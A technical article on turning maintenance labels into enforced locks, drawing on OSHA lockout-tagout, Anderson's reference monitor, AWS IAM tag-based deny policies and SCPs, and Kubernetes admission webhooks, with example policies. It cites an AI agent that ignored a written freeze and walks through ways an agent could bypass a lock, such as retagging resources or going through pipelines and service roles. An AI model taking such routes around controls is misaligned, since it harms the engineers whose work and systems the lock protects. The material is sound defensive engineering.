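# Enforcing maintenance labels with policy engines and tag-conditioned permissions

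## Labels and locks: the distinction from industrial safety

A maintenance label is a label, annotation, tag or status flag showing that somebody is working on a computer system. Engineers put it on databases, servers and disks in the hope that colleagues and automated programs will leave them alone, but the label alone does not prevent changes. A maintenance lock is a maintenance label together with a rule that refuses changes while the label is present. Since about 2013, cloud providers and open-source projects have built several ways to write such rules. The need for them has grown now that AI agents (programs in which a language model picks actions and carries them out) change the same systems. An agent can read a notice and still make changes, as one did in 2025 despite a written freeze.

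Factories had the same trouble with machines, and American law has separated the notice from the lock since 1989.

### The lockout-tagout rule

The rule is 29 CFR 1910.147, commonly known as lockout-tagout. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, wrote it for people who repair, clean or unjam machines and who can die if the power comes back on. *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), the OSHA notice that introduced the rule, describes a trainee who was reaching into a flour mixer when another worker hit the wrong switch. Nobody had followed the company's unwritten procedure for locking machines during maintenance. Of 83 deaths that OSHA analysed, 29 happened because someone accidentally turned on a machine. OSHA expected the rule to prevent about 122 deaths a year.

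OSHA's rule *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* defines lockout and tagout devices in nearly parallel terms. A worker who locks out a machine attaches a device, usually a padlock, to the point where the energy comes in, so that nobody can operate the machine until the device comes off. A worker who tags out a machine attaches a warning to the same point that nobody may operate it. The difference between preventing an action and forbidding it is central to enforcing maintenance labels.

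The point of attachment must also be an energy isolating device, such as a circuit breaker or a line valve, which physically blocks the flow of energy. Push buttons and selector switches do not count, because a padlock on the start button would leave the supply live.

OSHA requires employers who use tags to teach their workers that tags are "essentially warning devices", lack the physical restraint of a lock, and may give people a false sense of security. The fastening must be single-use and withstand at least 50 pounds of force, which helps keep the tag on the breaker but doesn't stop anyone from closing the breaker.

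An employer may rely on a tag alone if a breaker or valve cannot take a lock, or if it can take one but the employer can show that its tagging program protects workers as well as a lock would, with extra measures such as removing a valve's handle. OSHA meant the exception for unlockable equipment to shrink over time, and any machine installed or substantially rebuilt after 2 January 1990 must have isolating devices that accept a lock.

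OSHA acknowledged that tags do work in some places. Electric utilities and chemical plants had used them for years, and one company reported 488 million hours of work with 130 lost-time accidents, only one of which was even marginally related to tagging. OSHA found that the successful programs shared detailed procedures, extensive training, regular refreshers, and discipline for anyone who ignored a tag, including supervisors. It judged discipline the most critical of these and also the hardest to write into a regulation. This is a problem for anyone relying on labels to hold back software, because a script can't be trained or disciplined as a worker can.

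The person who puts on a lock or tag also takes it off. If that worker is away, the employer may remove the device, but only under a written procedure that it has trained people to follow. The employer must verify that the worker is not at the facility, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and make sure they know about the removal before they start work there again.

In a letter about the related rule for power plants, OSHA (2006) said that convenience does not justify removing a worker's lock, so a supervisor may not cut one off just because its owner is in another part of the building. OSHA (2000) had already reversed its 1995 advice and accepted that a master key can be used instead of bolt cutters to remove an absent worker's lock. The employer must control access to the key and still follow the absent-worker procedure. The computing counterpart of the master key is an emergency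 override, which engineers often call break-glass. It lets a named authority bypass or remove a maintenance lock, and its use is recorded.

### The orders-db example

Suppose a company keeps its customers' orders in a database named orders-db. Dana, a database administrator, is going to work on it under change record CHG-1042, a ticket that describes the planned work and gives its owner, approval state and times. Dana puts a maintenance label with the value CHG-1042 on orders-db and begins the work.

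Partway through, an alert fires, and the company's automation sends an AI agent to clear it. The agent tries to edit the configuration of orders-db, delete the database's disk, and deploy a new release of the application that uses the database. None of this is malicious, and on an ordinary day one of these actions might even be sensible, but each could wreck Dana's work. The edit goes to the system that runs the database, the deletion goes to the cloud provider, and the release goes through a deployment pipeline, which automatically tests new software and puts it into service.

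A resource is anything that an infrastructure interface can change, such as orders-db or its disk. A principal is the identity under which a request arrives, whether a person, a program or an agent makes the request. Dana and the agent are both principals. If the company has given the agent Dana's credentials, every rule applies to the agent's requests as if Dana had made them.

Dana is the lock holder, the person who placed the maintenance label and is entitled to remove it. The label's form depends on the platform. On Kubernetes, an open-source system for running applications across many machines, a label is a short key and value attached to an object. Kubernetes' *Labels and Selectors* says that labels are meaningful to users but do not directly imply "semantics to the core system". Users can add or change them at any time. An annotation is also a key and a value, but people do not use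 it to select objects. It can be long and unstructured, according to Kubernetes' *Annotations*, whereas a label's value is limited to 63 characters. So the number CHG-1042 fits in a label, but a sentence about what Dana is doing belongs in an annotation.

Cloud providers mostly call labels "tags". Amazon's server rental service, EC2, treats tags strictly as strings of characters with no semantic meaning, according to AWS's *Tag your Amazon EC2 resources*. It therefore treats a tag with the key "maintenance" no differently from one with the key "colour".

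### Labels that only one program obeys

Some labels do have an effect, because a program's developers wrote it to check for them. An example that suits orders-db is CloudNativePG, an operator (a program that manages other software on Kubernetes) that runs PostgreSQL databases and repairs them automatically. Dana may not want it making repairs during the maintenance. CloudNativePG's *Failure Modes* documents an annotation for this purpose, `cnpg.io/reconciliationLoop`. When Dana sets it to "disabled", the operator stops processing updates for the database and makes no automated changes to it.

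The annotation pauses only the operator, although it can easily be mistaken for a lock. The agent is a separate client, and the annotation doesn't prevent it from editing the same object or deleting the disk. The pause may even leave orders-db more vulnerable to the agent than having no annotation, because it also switches off self-healing and failover. Normally, if a standby copy of the database loses its disk, the operator builds a new copy from a backup, but it would not do so with the annotation in place.

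The pattern is common on Kubernetes. KubeVela's *Application Reconciliation Controls*, the documentation of a tool for delivering applications, recommends a pause label so that people can change resources by hand without the tool reverting their changes. The label's whole purpose is to let other clients through. Cluster API's *Supported Labels*, from a project for managing Kubernetes clusters, lists a "paused" annotation that every controller (a program that keeps resources in their intended state) must check for itself. A controller whose developers forgot the check would go ahead despite the annotation. These marks are useful, and in OSHA's terms they are all tags.

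To enforce a maintenance label on a program that never checks for it, a system needs a control between the program and the resource. This control combines a policy engine, which is software that evaluates written rules against a request and returns allow or deny, with an enforcement point, which sits on the request's path and blocks denied requests. The enforcement point does the job of the circuit breaker. Without it, the policy engine's decisions serve only as warnings, however good its rules are.

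### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a specification for this kind of checkpoint for half a century. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The Air Force was concerned that users who could write programs on the machine would use them to get at other people's data. Anderson's solution was the reference monitor, which drew on work by Lampson, Graham and Denning. It checks each attempt by a running program to reach data, devices or other programs against what the program's user is authorized to do. It also checks the kind of access, so a user may be allowed to read a file but not write to it.

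Anderson set three conditions for any mechanism that implements the idea:

- It must always be invoked. Computers of the period did check memory references, but mainly those of users' programs. The operating system usually ran with the check suspended or set to allow everything, so an attacker who could get the operating system to act on their behalf was past the barrier. Anderson therefore wanted the check to cover the operating system as well.
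- It must be tamper-proof. Anderson thought this self-evident, since nobody can vouch for a mechanism that somebody else is able to alter.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test. Operating systems already ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and Anderson saw no practical way to validate the whole of one. The part that enforces security had to be separate and much smaller.

I think Anderson's conditions also apply to an AI agent clearing an alert, even though the agent is not the malicious user he had in mind. A program that keeps looking for a way to finish its task may find a route that no one thought to block.

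### Four tests for a maintenance lock

Put together, the factory rule and the reference monitor give four tests:

1. The lock checks every path to a change.
2. Only the lock holder or a named authority can remove the label.
3. The holder can still work.
4. The lock ends cleanly.

The first combines Anderson's "always invoked" with OSHA's requirement that workers fix a device to each energy isolating device on the machine. A machine with two power supplies is still dangerous if only one is padlocked. Orders-db has at least three routes, and a rule on the first does not cover the disk or the release. CloudNativePG's *Labels and Annotations* explains that, by default, the resources the operator creates for a database do not inherit the database's labels. A rule that reads labels on the disk could therefore find none. Anderson's point about the operating system also applies. If the agent asks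 the pipeline to make a change, the request arrives under the pipeline's identity, which may have far wider permissions than the agent's.

If the policy engine crashes or does not answer, the enforcement point either lets requests through, which is called failing open, or refuses them, which is called failing closed. A lock that fails open has a path without a check, but only until the outage ends.

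Software differs most from a padlock on the second test. Dana's label is text, and any principal with permission to edit that text can remove it. The agent could remove the label in one request and edit the database in the next, and a rule that checked only for the label would allow both. The rule therefore has to protect the label as well as the resource, and the rule itself needs protection. CloudNativePG has another annotation that turns off its own validation of changes to an object, so anyone who can annotate the object can disable the check. OSHA's absent-worker procedure applies almost word for word to the named authority, who must confirm that Dana is unavailable, try to contact Dana, and make sure Dana knows the label was removed before returning to work.

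The requirement that the holder can still work has no parallel in Anderson, and it is where the comparison with factories is weakest. A padlock on a breaker does not get in the fitter's way, because the fitter works on the dead machine by hand. Dana, however, works through the same interfaces as the agent, so a rule that refuses every change also blocks Dana. Dana would then have to remove the label to get anything done, leaving orders-db unprotected. The nearest industrial case is a machine that needs power for a test. The OSHA procedure is to clear away tools and people, remove the devices, run the test, cut the power and put the devices back, so the machine is unlocked during the test. Software can avoid that gap because a rule can depend on who makes the request, but only if the agent has its own identity.

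Work by several people is harder to protect with a label. In a factory, each crew member hangs a personal lock on a shared box that holds the keys to the machine's locks, and the box stays shut until the last personal lock is off. A Kubernetes object can carry only one label with a given key. If Dana and a colleague rely on the same label, whoever finishes first may remove it while the other is still working.

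Ending cleanly means that the lock lasts exactly as long as the work. Before a factory worker removes a lock, someone inspects the machine and checks that everybody is clear of it, and the people who use the machine are told about the removal before the machine restarts. If a shift changes in mid-repair, there must be an orderly handover from one worker's lock to the next. Software locks can last too long or end too early. CloudNativePG's documentation warns users to remove the pause annotation once they have fixed the problem, because a forgotten one leaves the database without failover. Even a deliberate removal can be incomplete if the operator has copied a label from the database to the pods (the groups of containers in which it runs), because deleting the label from the database leaves the copies in place. An automatic expiry time would remove forgotten locks, but if CHG-1042 overran,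 the lock would expire while Dana was still making the change.

Anderson's condition about size is not on the list because it concerns how anyone could know that a lock passes. Dana's colleagues can read and test a ten-line rule much more easily than one spread over a dozen systems. The factory rule likewise requires the worker to verify, after the locks are on and before work starts, that the machine is cut off from its energy. Before touching any data, Dana can do the same by sending a harmless edit to orders-db under another identity, then testing the disk and the pipeline in the same way.

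## From 2013: AWS permissions that depend on a resource's tags

On Amazon Web Services (AWS), requests to stop a server or delete a disk already pass through an enforcement point called Identity and Access Management (IAM), which AWS launched in mid-2010. IAM checks each request against policies, which are documents made up of statements. A statement has an effect (allow or deny), a list of actions, the resources it covers and, optionally, some conditions. The company can therefore enforce Dana's label by writing a condition that reads it, without building a checkpoint.

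Administrators could not write such a condition for servers until 2013. Before then, according to AWS's *Demystifying EC2 Resource-Level Permissions*, they could let somebody use an EC2 action, such as stopping servers, but could not limit that person to particular servers. On 8 July 2013, AWS (2013) announced permissions for individual resources in EC2 and in RDS, its managed database service, and let policies identify those resources by tag. A company could then let developers delete servers tagged "Development" but not those tagged "Production". For EC2, the permissions at first covered only four actions on servers (reboot, start, stop and terminate) and three on disks (attach, delete and detach), according to AWS's *Resource-Level Permissions for EC2 and RDS Resources* (2013).

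AWS suggested that customers reuse the tags they already kept for cost reports. A tag that assigned a server's cost to a department could now also control who could delete the server, so permission to edit tags became far more sensitive.

AWS later extended tag-based permissions to people. Administrators could already tag users and roles inside AWS (a role is an identity that a person or program takes on for a session), according to AWS's *Rely on employee attributes from your corporate directory to create fine-grained permissions*. In November 2019, AWS also let companies pass in attributes from their own directories, such as an employee's team (AWS, 2019). Policies can then compare the person's tag with the resource's. AWS calls this attribute-based access control (ABAC). A basic maintenance lock needs only the tag on the resource.

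### How AWS decides a request

AWS first checks all the policies that apply to a request for a matching deny statement, and refuses the request if it finds one (AWS, 2025). Otherwise, it looks for a statement that allows the action, and refuses by default if there is none. This default doesn't apply to the account's root user, the identity that comes with the account, which starts with full access.

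AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* calls a refusal explicit when a deny statement causes it and implicit when no permission has been granted. A maintenance lock should use an explicit deny, which applies even if the agent's role allows every action. If the agent cannot delete Dana's disk only because nobody has given it permission, an administrator who later widens the agent's role may remove the protection without noticing.

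### A policy that reads the maintenance tag

When a request arrives, AWS collects facts about it under names called condition keys. Three of them concern tags on resources:

- `aws:ResourceTag/maintenance` holds the value of the maintenance tag that is already on the resource.
- `aws:RequestTag/maintenance` holds the value that the request itself carries for that tag, usually because the caller wants to set it.
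- `aws:TagKeys` lists the names of all the tags in the request, without their values.

If the agent asks AWS to delete the disk of orders-db, only `aws:ResourceTag/maintenance` is present, with the value CHG-1042. If the agent asks to change the tag to "done", all three are present. The resource tag is still CHG-1042, the request tag is "done", and the list of tag names contains "maintenance".

The following policy denies requests to stop, modify or delete anything that has a maintenance tag. The account number is a placeholder for the company's own, and Dana uses the `db-maintenance` role for this kind of work.

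```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "DenyChangesDuringMaintenance",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": [
      "ec2:StopInstances",
      "ec2:RebootInstances",
      "ec2:TerminateInstances",
      "ec2:ModifyInstanceAttribute",
      "ec2:DetachVolume",
      "ec2:ModifyVolume",
      "ec2:DeleteVolume",
      "rds:StopDBInstance",
      "rds:ModifyDBInstance",
      "rds:DeleteDBInstance"
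    ],
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "Null": { "aws:ResourceTag/maintenance": "false" },
      "ArnNotEquals": {
        "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/db-maintenance"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

`Sid` is only a name for the statement. The actions cover EC2 servers ("instances"), their disks ("volumes") and RDS databases. The asterisk after `Resource` makes the statement apply to every resource in the account, and the conditions narrow that set.

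`Null` set to "false" means the tag must not be null, so this condition is true when the resource has a maintenance tag. The tag can name any change record, so the same policy works for CHG-1042 and next week's change. Dana should still give the tag a value, because AWS describes this check as true when the tag exists and has a value. `ArnNotEquals` is true for every caller except Dana's role. It compares identities by their Amazon Resource Names (ARNs), the long form AWS uses.

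AWS applies the deny only if both conditions are true. When the agent asks to delete a tagged disk, both are true because the caller is not `db-maintenance`, so AWS refuses. When Dana asks, the identity condition is false, so the deny does not apply. Dana still needs an allow statement from another policy, since this one grants no permissions.

Because all conditions must hold, adding a tag to the `Null` condition makes the policy cover fewer resources. If an administrator added "freeze" to lock resources with that tag as well, AWS would deny changes only to resources that have both tags. Each tag needs its own deny statement. AWS's *How does IAM evaluation logic work for an explicit Deny policy* warns about this mistake, in which AWS keeps allowing an action until every condition is met.

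In this kind of condition, AWS ignores letter case in a tag's name but not in its value. The policy above therefore also matches a tag that Dana has typed as "Maintenance", while a rule with the value CHG-1042 would not match "chg-1042".

### What happens when the tag is missing

Most resources have no maintenance tag, so the policy must also work correctly without one. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* lists what each operator returns. In the table, the string operators compare the tag with CHG-1042, and `Null` checks only whether the tag exists. In a deny statement, "true" means AWS refuses the request if the statement's other conditions are also true.

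| Condition on `aws:ResourceTag/maintenance` | Tag is CHG-1042 | Tag has another value | No tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| `StringEquals` | true | false | false |
| `StringNotEquals` | false | true | true |
| `StringEqualsIfExists` | true | false | true |
| `StringNotEqualsIfExists` | false | true | true |
| `Null` set to "false" | true | true | false |
| `Null` set to "true" | false | false | true |

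Mistakes happen in the cases in the right-hand column. A deny with `StringNotEquals` on its own blocks changes to every untagged resource, which could halt a company's operations. Adding `IfExists` doesn't prevent this, despite its name. It makes the condition true when the tag is missing, so an allow statement lets the request through but a deny statement refuses it.

Conditions on `aws:TagKeys` need extra care because that key can hold several tag names. With the prefix `ForAnyValue`, at least one name must match, so the condition is false for a request without tags. With `ForAllValues`, every name must match, but the condition is also true for a request without tags. AWS advises adding a `Null` check to rule out that case.

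The maintenance policy fails open, meaning that it does not apply when the tag is missing, whether because there is no maintenance, Dana forgot the tag or somebody removed it. A company could reverse this by denying changes unless the tag has the value "none". Untagged resources would then be locked, but the company would have to tag all its resources, and IAM would deny every change the rule covers in services that do not pass their tags to it. Most companies would probably find this too burdensome, at least outside a small group of critical databases.

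### Limiting the lock to a time window

AWS includes the time in every request as `aws:CurrentTime`. To limit the lock to three hours, an administrator could add these lines to the policy's conditions:

```json
"DateGreaterThan": { "aws:CurrentTime": "2026-12-05T20:00:00Z" },
"DateLessThan": { "aws:CurrentTime": "2026-12-05T23:00:00Z" }
```

The deny would now apply only between 20:00 and 23:00. Dana would find it easier to put the end time in a tag and have the policy read it, but AWS's date operators do not accept variables. So somebody with permission to edit policies has to write in the hours for each change, and two jobs with different hours need two statements.

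If CHG-1042 runs past 23:00, the lock ends but the tag stays, so a colleague who checks still sees a maintenance label on a disk that is no longer locked.

### Protecting the tag

The agent could still remove the tag first. AWS's *Control access to EC2 resources using resource tags* advises administrators who restrict access by tag to consider denying users permission to add or remove those tags.

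An agent that can't delete the tag can still overwrite it if it has permission to use `ec2:CreateTags`. A resource can hold only one value for each tag name, so creating a tag that already exists replaces the old value. If a policy looked for the value CHG-1042, the agent could set the tag to "done" and the condition would become false. The policy above checks only for the tag's presence, so it would still apply, but the tag would no longer identify the change that Dana is making.

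An agent may well have this permission for ordinary reasons. Since March 2017 EC2 has let people tag a server as they create it, which requires `ec2:CreateTags` as well as permission to create the server. deGraaf (2023) found in *Introduction to AWS Attribute-Based Access Control*, a review for the security firm NCC Group, that this makes it easy to grant excessive tagging permissions by accident. EC2's `ec2:CreateAction` condition key can limit the permission to tags set while creating a resource.

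AWS has published a policy for protecting tags across a whole company. It is a service control policy (SCP), which a company attaches to some or all of its AWS accounts through a service called AWS Organizations. An SCP never grants permissions. It limits what users and roles in those accounts can do, whatever their own policies allow. AWS's *Securing resource tags used for authorization using a service control policy* uses the example of a tag called `access-project`, which determines which project's staff may use a resource. The main statement works as follows:

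- `"Effect": "Deny"` makes it a prohibition, so no allow statement elsewhere can override it.
- `ec2:CreateTags` and `ec2:DeleteTags` are the prohibited actions. AWS includes the former because it also permits overwriting.
- `"Resource": "*"` applies the prohibition to any resource.
- The `StringNotEquals` operator has two lines. One is true if the resource's `access-project` tag differs from the caller's own tag of that name. The other is true if the caller is not the administrator role `iam-admin`.
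- `Null` with the value `false` requires the resource to have an `access-project` tag. Without this line, `StringNotEquals` would be true for untagged resources, and people could not tag them.

AWS therefore refuses a tag change if the resource has a project tag and the caller belongs to a different project. Another statement covers resources that have no project tag yet. It uses `aws:TagKeys` to detect an attempt to add one and `aws:RequestTag` to require that its value match the caller's project. The last statement denies all tag changes to callers who have no project tag. The `iam-admin` role is exempt from all three statements.

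AWS says its aim is that only the administrator can change the project tag once it is set, but the published conditions seem to fall slightly short of that. A project member could ask to delete the tag while naming its current value. Because that value matches the member's own tag, none of the three statements would apply. AWS's *Example SCPs for tagging resources* includes a shorter version of the policy, which AWS labels as incomplete and in need of testing before use.

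A maintenance tag can have a stricter rule because it doesn't need to be editable by a whole project team. This statement reserves tag changes on any labelled resource for Dana's role and the administrator:

```json
{
  "Sid": "ReserveTagsDuringMaintenance",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "ec2:CreateTags",
    "ec2:DeleteTags",
    "rds:AddTagsToResource",
    "rds:RemoveTagsFromResource"
  ],
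  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Null": { "aws:ResourceTag/maintenance": "false" },
    "ArnNotEquals": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn": [
        "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/db-maintenance",
        "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/org-admins/iam-admin"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The statement blocks changes to all the tags on a labelled resource, including the ones for cost reports. That is a little restrictive, but a narrower rule that looked for "maintenance" in `aws:TagKeys` would miss a deletion request that named no tags.

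The company also needs to control who can add the label, since otherwise the agent could put a maintenance tag on somebody else's server and lock them out. A further statement can deny any request whose `aws:TagKeys` include "maintenance" unless it comes from one of the two roles. This statement should use `ForAnyValue:StringEqualsIgnoreCase`, because the usual `StringEquals` is case-sensitive and would let the agent add a tag called "Maintenance", which would also trigger the lock.

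Tag rules are easy to get wrong, and deGraaf found faulty ones in AWS's documentation. Several examples checked the tag a caller wanted to set but not the tag already on the resource. A caller with such a policy could take over another project's resources by retagging them with the caller's project.

### Who is exempt

Attached to the company's accounts as an SCP, the two maintenance statements apply to nearly everyone in them, including the pipeline's role and the root users. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* gives three important exceptions:

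- SCPs do not apply to users and roles in the management account, from which the company runs its AWS organization.
- They do not apply to service-linked roles, which AWS services use to do their own work.
- They do not apply to people from outside the organization who have been given access to a resource by its own policy.

The management account is a natural place for an emergency override, but running an AI agent there is a very bad idea. Service-linked roles are easier to overlook. EC2 Auto Scaling, which adds and removes servers to suit demand, uses such a role to terminate servers. If Dana's server belongs to an Auto Scaling group and the agent shrinks the group, the service may delete the server despite its tag. An administrator in the management account can also switch SCPs off for the whole organization. AWS then detaches every SCP, and switching the feature back on does not reattach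 them.

The exemption for Dana also has a weakness, because `aws:PrincipalArn` identifies the role, not the person using it. Anyone who can take on `db-maintenance` can edit orders-db and remove the tag, so the agent must not be able to take on that role or get a service to use it. A caller with the `iam:PassRole` permission can hand a role to a service, for example when starting a server that will act under that role. AWS warns that conditions on a role's tags do not work reliably for `iam:PassRole`, so administrators have to name each permitted role.

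### Services and actions that ignore tags

AWS added tags to many services long after launching them, and added tag-based permissions later still. Some services accept tags but do not use them to control access. AWS's *How can I control access with resource tags in an IAM policy?* gives two examples: Route 53 hosted zones, which hold the records that direct traffic to a company's internet addresses, and clusters of DynamoDB Accelerator, a cache for one of Amazon's databases. Administrators can tag both, but the tags cannot restrict who changes them. If the application finds orders-db through a Route 53 record, the agent could redirect the application's traffic without touching anything the lock protects. Administrators can protect the Route 53 hosted zone by naming it in the policy, but this does not use the label.

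Support can also vary within a service. In 2023 deGraaf found that Amazon's file storage service, S3, could use tags to control some actions on stored files but not to prevent anyone from overwriting or deleting them. AWS has been filling such gaps, so these lists go out of date. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot "AccessDenied" errors with IAM tag-based access control?* directs administrators to a reference table for each service, which shows the condition keys that each action and resource type currently supports. Checking the table matters more for deny rules, such as the maintenance lock, because they silently let a request through if the tag is unavailable. An allow rule that requires the tag would grant nothing, and somebody would soon complain.

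Even where support is complete, a tag covers only the resource it is on. An EC2 server and its disk are separate resources with separate tags, so Dana's tag on the server doesn't stop a request to delete the disk. EC2 won't delete a disk while it is attached to a server, but Dana might detach it during the work. Similarly, many of an RDS database's settings are in a "parameter group", a separate resource that several databases can share. An agent that edits the parameter group orders-db uses changes the database without sending a request that names it.

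The rule that protects the tag has to cover every tagging action, and the names of these actions vary by service. EC2 uses `CreateTags`, RDS uses `AddTagsToResource`, and several others use `TagResource`. Callers can't get around the rule by using AWS's general tagging interface, which works across services, because they also need the service's own permission, such as `ec2:DeleteTags`.

SCPs have a size limit, which restricts how many actions they can list. AWS's published policy covered four services and used 2,859 of the 5,120 bytes then allowed, and each group of accounts could have at most five policies. Since 15 May 2026, according to Towards the Cloud, a website about AWS, companies can attach ten policies of up to 10,240 characters each.

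A new tag may not affect permissions immediately. AWS says a tag change can take up to five minutes to affect permissions in KMS, its encryption key service, even though the tag may already be visible. It gives no such figure for EC2 or RDS, but warns that changes across IAM and other services, including changes to tags used for access, are not always visible immediately. Dana should therefore test the lock before starting work. Since 2013, EC2 has had a `DryRun` option that checks whether a caller is authorized without carrying out the request. If the lock is in effect, EC2 should refuse a dry run of the disk's deletion sent under the agent's role.

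### The orders-db example on AWS

Suppose orders-db runs on Kubernetes, on rented EC2 servers, and stores its data on an EC2 disk. The company has attached the two maintenance statements as an SCP. Dana's label on the Kubernetes object does not apply in AWS, so Dana also tags the disk and the server with CHG-1042, then runs the dry run.

The agent's attempt to delete the disk fails. It also fails if the agent goes through Kubernetes, where deleting a database's storage can cause a helper program to delete the underlying disk. The helper calls AWS under its own role, but the SCP covers that role too.

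The other two attempts succeed. The agent edits the configuration of orders-db through Kubernetes, and IAM does not evaluate changes to objects inside a Kubernetes cluster. The new release also goes from the pipeline to Kubernetes and uses none of the listed AWS actions on a tagged resource. The policy would work somewhat better if orders-db ran on RDS, because AWS would treat most direct edits to the database as `rds:ModifyDBInstance` and refuse them. An agent with a database password could still log in and drop a table, because the policy does not govern commands sent to the database itself.

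The lock therefore fails the test of checking every path, though it is strong on the one it does check. It controls removal of the label better, since only `db-maintenance`, `iam-admin` and principals outside the SCP's reach can change the tag. The company can use `iam-admin` as its named authority. But if Dana's whole team shares `db-maintenance`, any of them can remove the label without telling Dana. AWS does not check that Dana is away or has been warned, so the company needs a written procedure for checking this, as a factory does.

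The lock meets the requirement that its holder can still work. Dana can edit, stop and restart the tagged server under the `db-maintenance` role, while AWS refuses the same requests from the agent. This works only if the agent has its own role.

Tags don't expire, so Dana has to remove them from the server and the disk separately. A tag left on the disk will block the next person who tries to resize the disk, perhaps months after CHG-1042 has closed.

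## From 2017: Kubernetes webhooks that reject changes to labelled objects

AWS permissions do not govern changes inside a Kubernetes cluster, so the agent could still edit orders-db. Kubernetes controls those changes through its API server, which receives requests to change the cluster and stores the changes it accepts. Since version 1.9, released in December 2017, administrators have been able to connect their own rules to the API server through admission webhooks. These rules can check labels, so they can reject changes to objects that carry Dana's maintenance label.

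### How a request passes through the API server

Suppose the agent asks Kubernetes to change the memory setting of orders-db. The API server handles the request in five steps:

1. **Authentication.** The API server establishes which principal sent the request.
2. **Authorization.** It checks whether that principal may make this kind of request. Most clusters use role-based access control (RBAC), in which administrators grant roles such as "may update databases in this namespace". A namespace is a named section of a cluster.
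3. **Mutating admission.** Programs that administrators have registered for this step can alter the object, for example to fill in a default setting.
4. **Validating admission.** The API server checks that the object is well formed, and then other registered programs accept or reject it.
5. **Storage.** The API server saves the object, and controllers begin to act on it.

Steps 3 and 4 make up admission control. A lock belongs in step 4 because objects can still change after a mutating program has seen them, as Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* warns.

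Authorization alone cannot provide the lock. RBAC can limit a role to objects of certain kinds or with certain names, but Kyverno's *Block Updates and Deletes* points out that more complex environments often need finer control. RBAC also has no deny rules, so an administrator would have to rewrite the agent's role to keep it away from orders-db for one evening, then restore the role after the work.

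### What a webhook receives

A webhook is a web address that the API server calls during admission. The API server sends a description of the request to the program at that address, which is often a policy engine, and waits for an answer. Four fields in the description matter for a maintenance lock:

- `operation` is CREATE, UPDATE, DELETE or CONNECT. The last covers requests such as opening a command line inside a running container.
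- `userInfo` gives the caller's username and groups.
- `object` is the object as it would be after the request.
- `oldObject` is the object as it is now.

| Operation | `object` | `oldObject` |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE | the new object | empty |
| UPDATE | the proposed version | the stored version |
| DELETE | empty | the stored version |
| CONNECT | options for the connection | empty |

When the agent asks to delete orders-db, there is no proposed version of the object. A rule that checks `object` for the maintenance label finds nothing and allows the deletion, so a delete rule has to check `oldObject`. Early webhooks could not do this because they received neither version of the object for deletions, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-492* (2019), the enhancement proposal that prepared webhooks for general use. The proposal added the old version and made the API server send a separate description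 of each object in a bulk deletion. A webhook can therefore block the deletion of orders-db even when the agent tries to delete every database in the namespace with one command.

The program replies with `allowed` set to true or false and can add a message for the caller. It can refuse for any reason its developers can program. The sample refusal in the Kubernetes documentation reads "You cannot do this because it is Tuesday and your name starts with A". According to Open Policy Agent's *Overview & Architecture*, one refusal stops a request even if every other webhook allows it.

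### Kyverno's rule for protected Services

Few companies write these programs from scratch. Kyverno is a policy engine for Kubernetes that reads its rules from objects in the cluster. Patel's *Deny Rules! Fine-Grained Kubernetes Access Controls with Kyverno* (July 2020) showed how to use it to stop a user from deleting an application labelled "critical" even though the user's role allowed the deletion.

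Kyverno has since published a fuller policy, which blocks changes to any Service with the label `protected=true`. (A Service is an object that gives a group of pods a stable network address.) It works as follows:

- `validationFailureAction: Enforce` makes Kyverno refuse requests that break the rule. In audit mode, it would only report them.
- `background: false` leaves the rule out of Kyverno's scans of stored objects. A scan has no caller and no operation, so there would be nothing to judge.
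- `match` selects Services that have the label.
- `exclude` exempts callers who hold `cluster-admin`, the role with full control of a cluster.
- `deny` refuses the request if the operation is UPDATE or DELETE.
- `message` gives the caller the reason and advises them to find a cluster administrator.

The rule should also stop ordinary users from adding the label to an existing Service, because the proposed version would carry it.

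The exemption is a poor fit for a maintenance lock because it lets through every program that an administrator has installed with `cluster-admin`, perhaps including the agent. Dana would also need full control of the cluster to keep working on one database.

### The same rule in Gatekeeper

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general policy engine with its own language, Rego. Gatekeeper connects it to Kubernetes. According to Kubernetes' *OPA Gatekeeper*, Styra donated the first version of Gatekeeper, then worked with Google, Microsoft and Red Hat on the third, on which the current version builds.

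Gatekeeper splits a rule into two objects. A constraint template holds the logic, and a constraint applies it to particular kinds of object with particular values, much as a program calls a function. This template refuses updates and deletions of objects that have a given label:

```yaml
apiVersion: templates.gatekeeper.sh/v1
kind: ConstraintTemplate
metadata:
  name: blocklabelledchanges
spec:
  crd:
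    spec:
      names:
        kind: BlockLabelledChanges
      validation:
        openAPIV3Schema:
          type: object
          properties:
            label:
              type: string
            value:
              type: string
            exemptGroups:
              type: array
              items:
                type: string
  targets:
    - target: admission.k8s.gatekeeper.sh
      code:
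        - engine: Rego
          source:
            rego: |
              package blocklabelledchanges

              stored contains input.review.oldObject if {
                input.review.operation in {"UPDATE", "DELETE"}
              }

              stored contains input.review.object if {
                input.review.operation == "DELETE"
              }

              exempt if {
                some group in input.review.userInfo.groups
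                group in input.parameters.exemptGroups
              }

              violation contains {"msg": msg} if {
                some item in stored
                item.metadata.labels[input.parameters.label] == input.parameters.value
                not exempt
                msg := "This object is protected. Ask an administrator."
              }
            version: "v1"
```

The constraint applies the template to Services:

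```yaml
apiVersion: constraints.gatekeeper.sh/v1beta1
kind: BlockLabelledChanges
metadata:
  name: protected-services
spec:
  match:
    kinds:
      - apiGroups: [""]
        kinds: ["Service"]
  parameters:
    label: protected
    value: "true"
    exemptGroups: ["system:masters"]
```

`stored` collects the object as it was before the request, and `violation` rejects the request if that object has the label and the caller is not exempt. For deletions, the template checks both fields because Gatekeeper's *Admission Review Input* lists `oldObject` for updates only, while the Kubernetes and OPA pages also list it for deletions.

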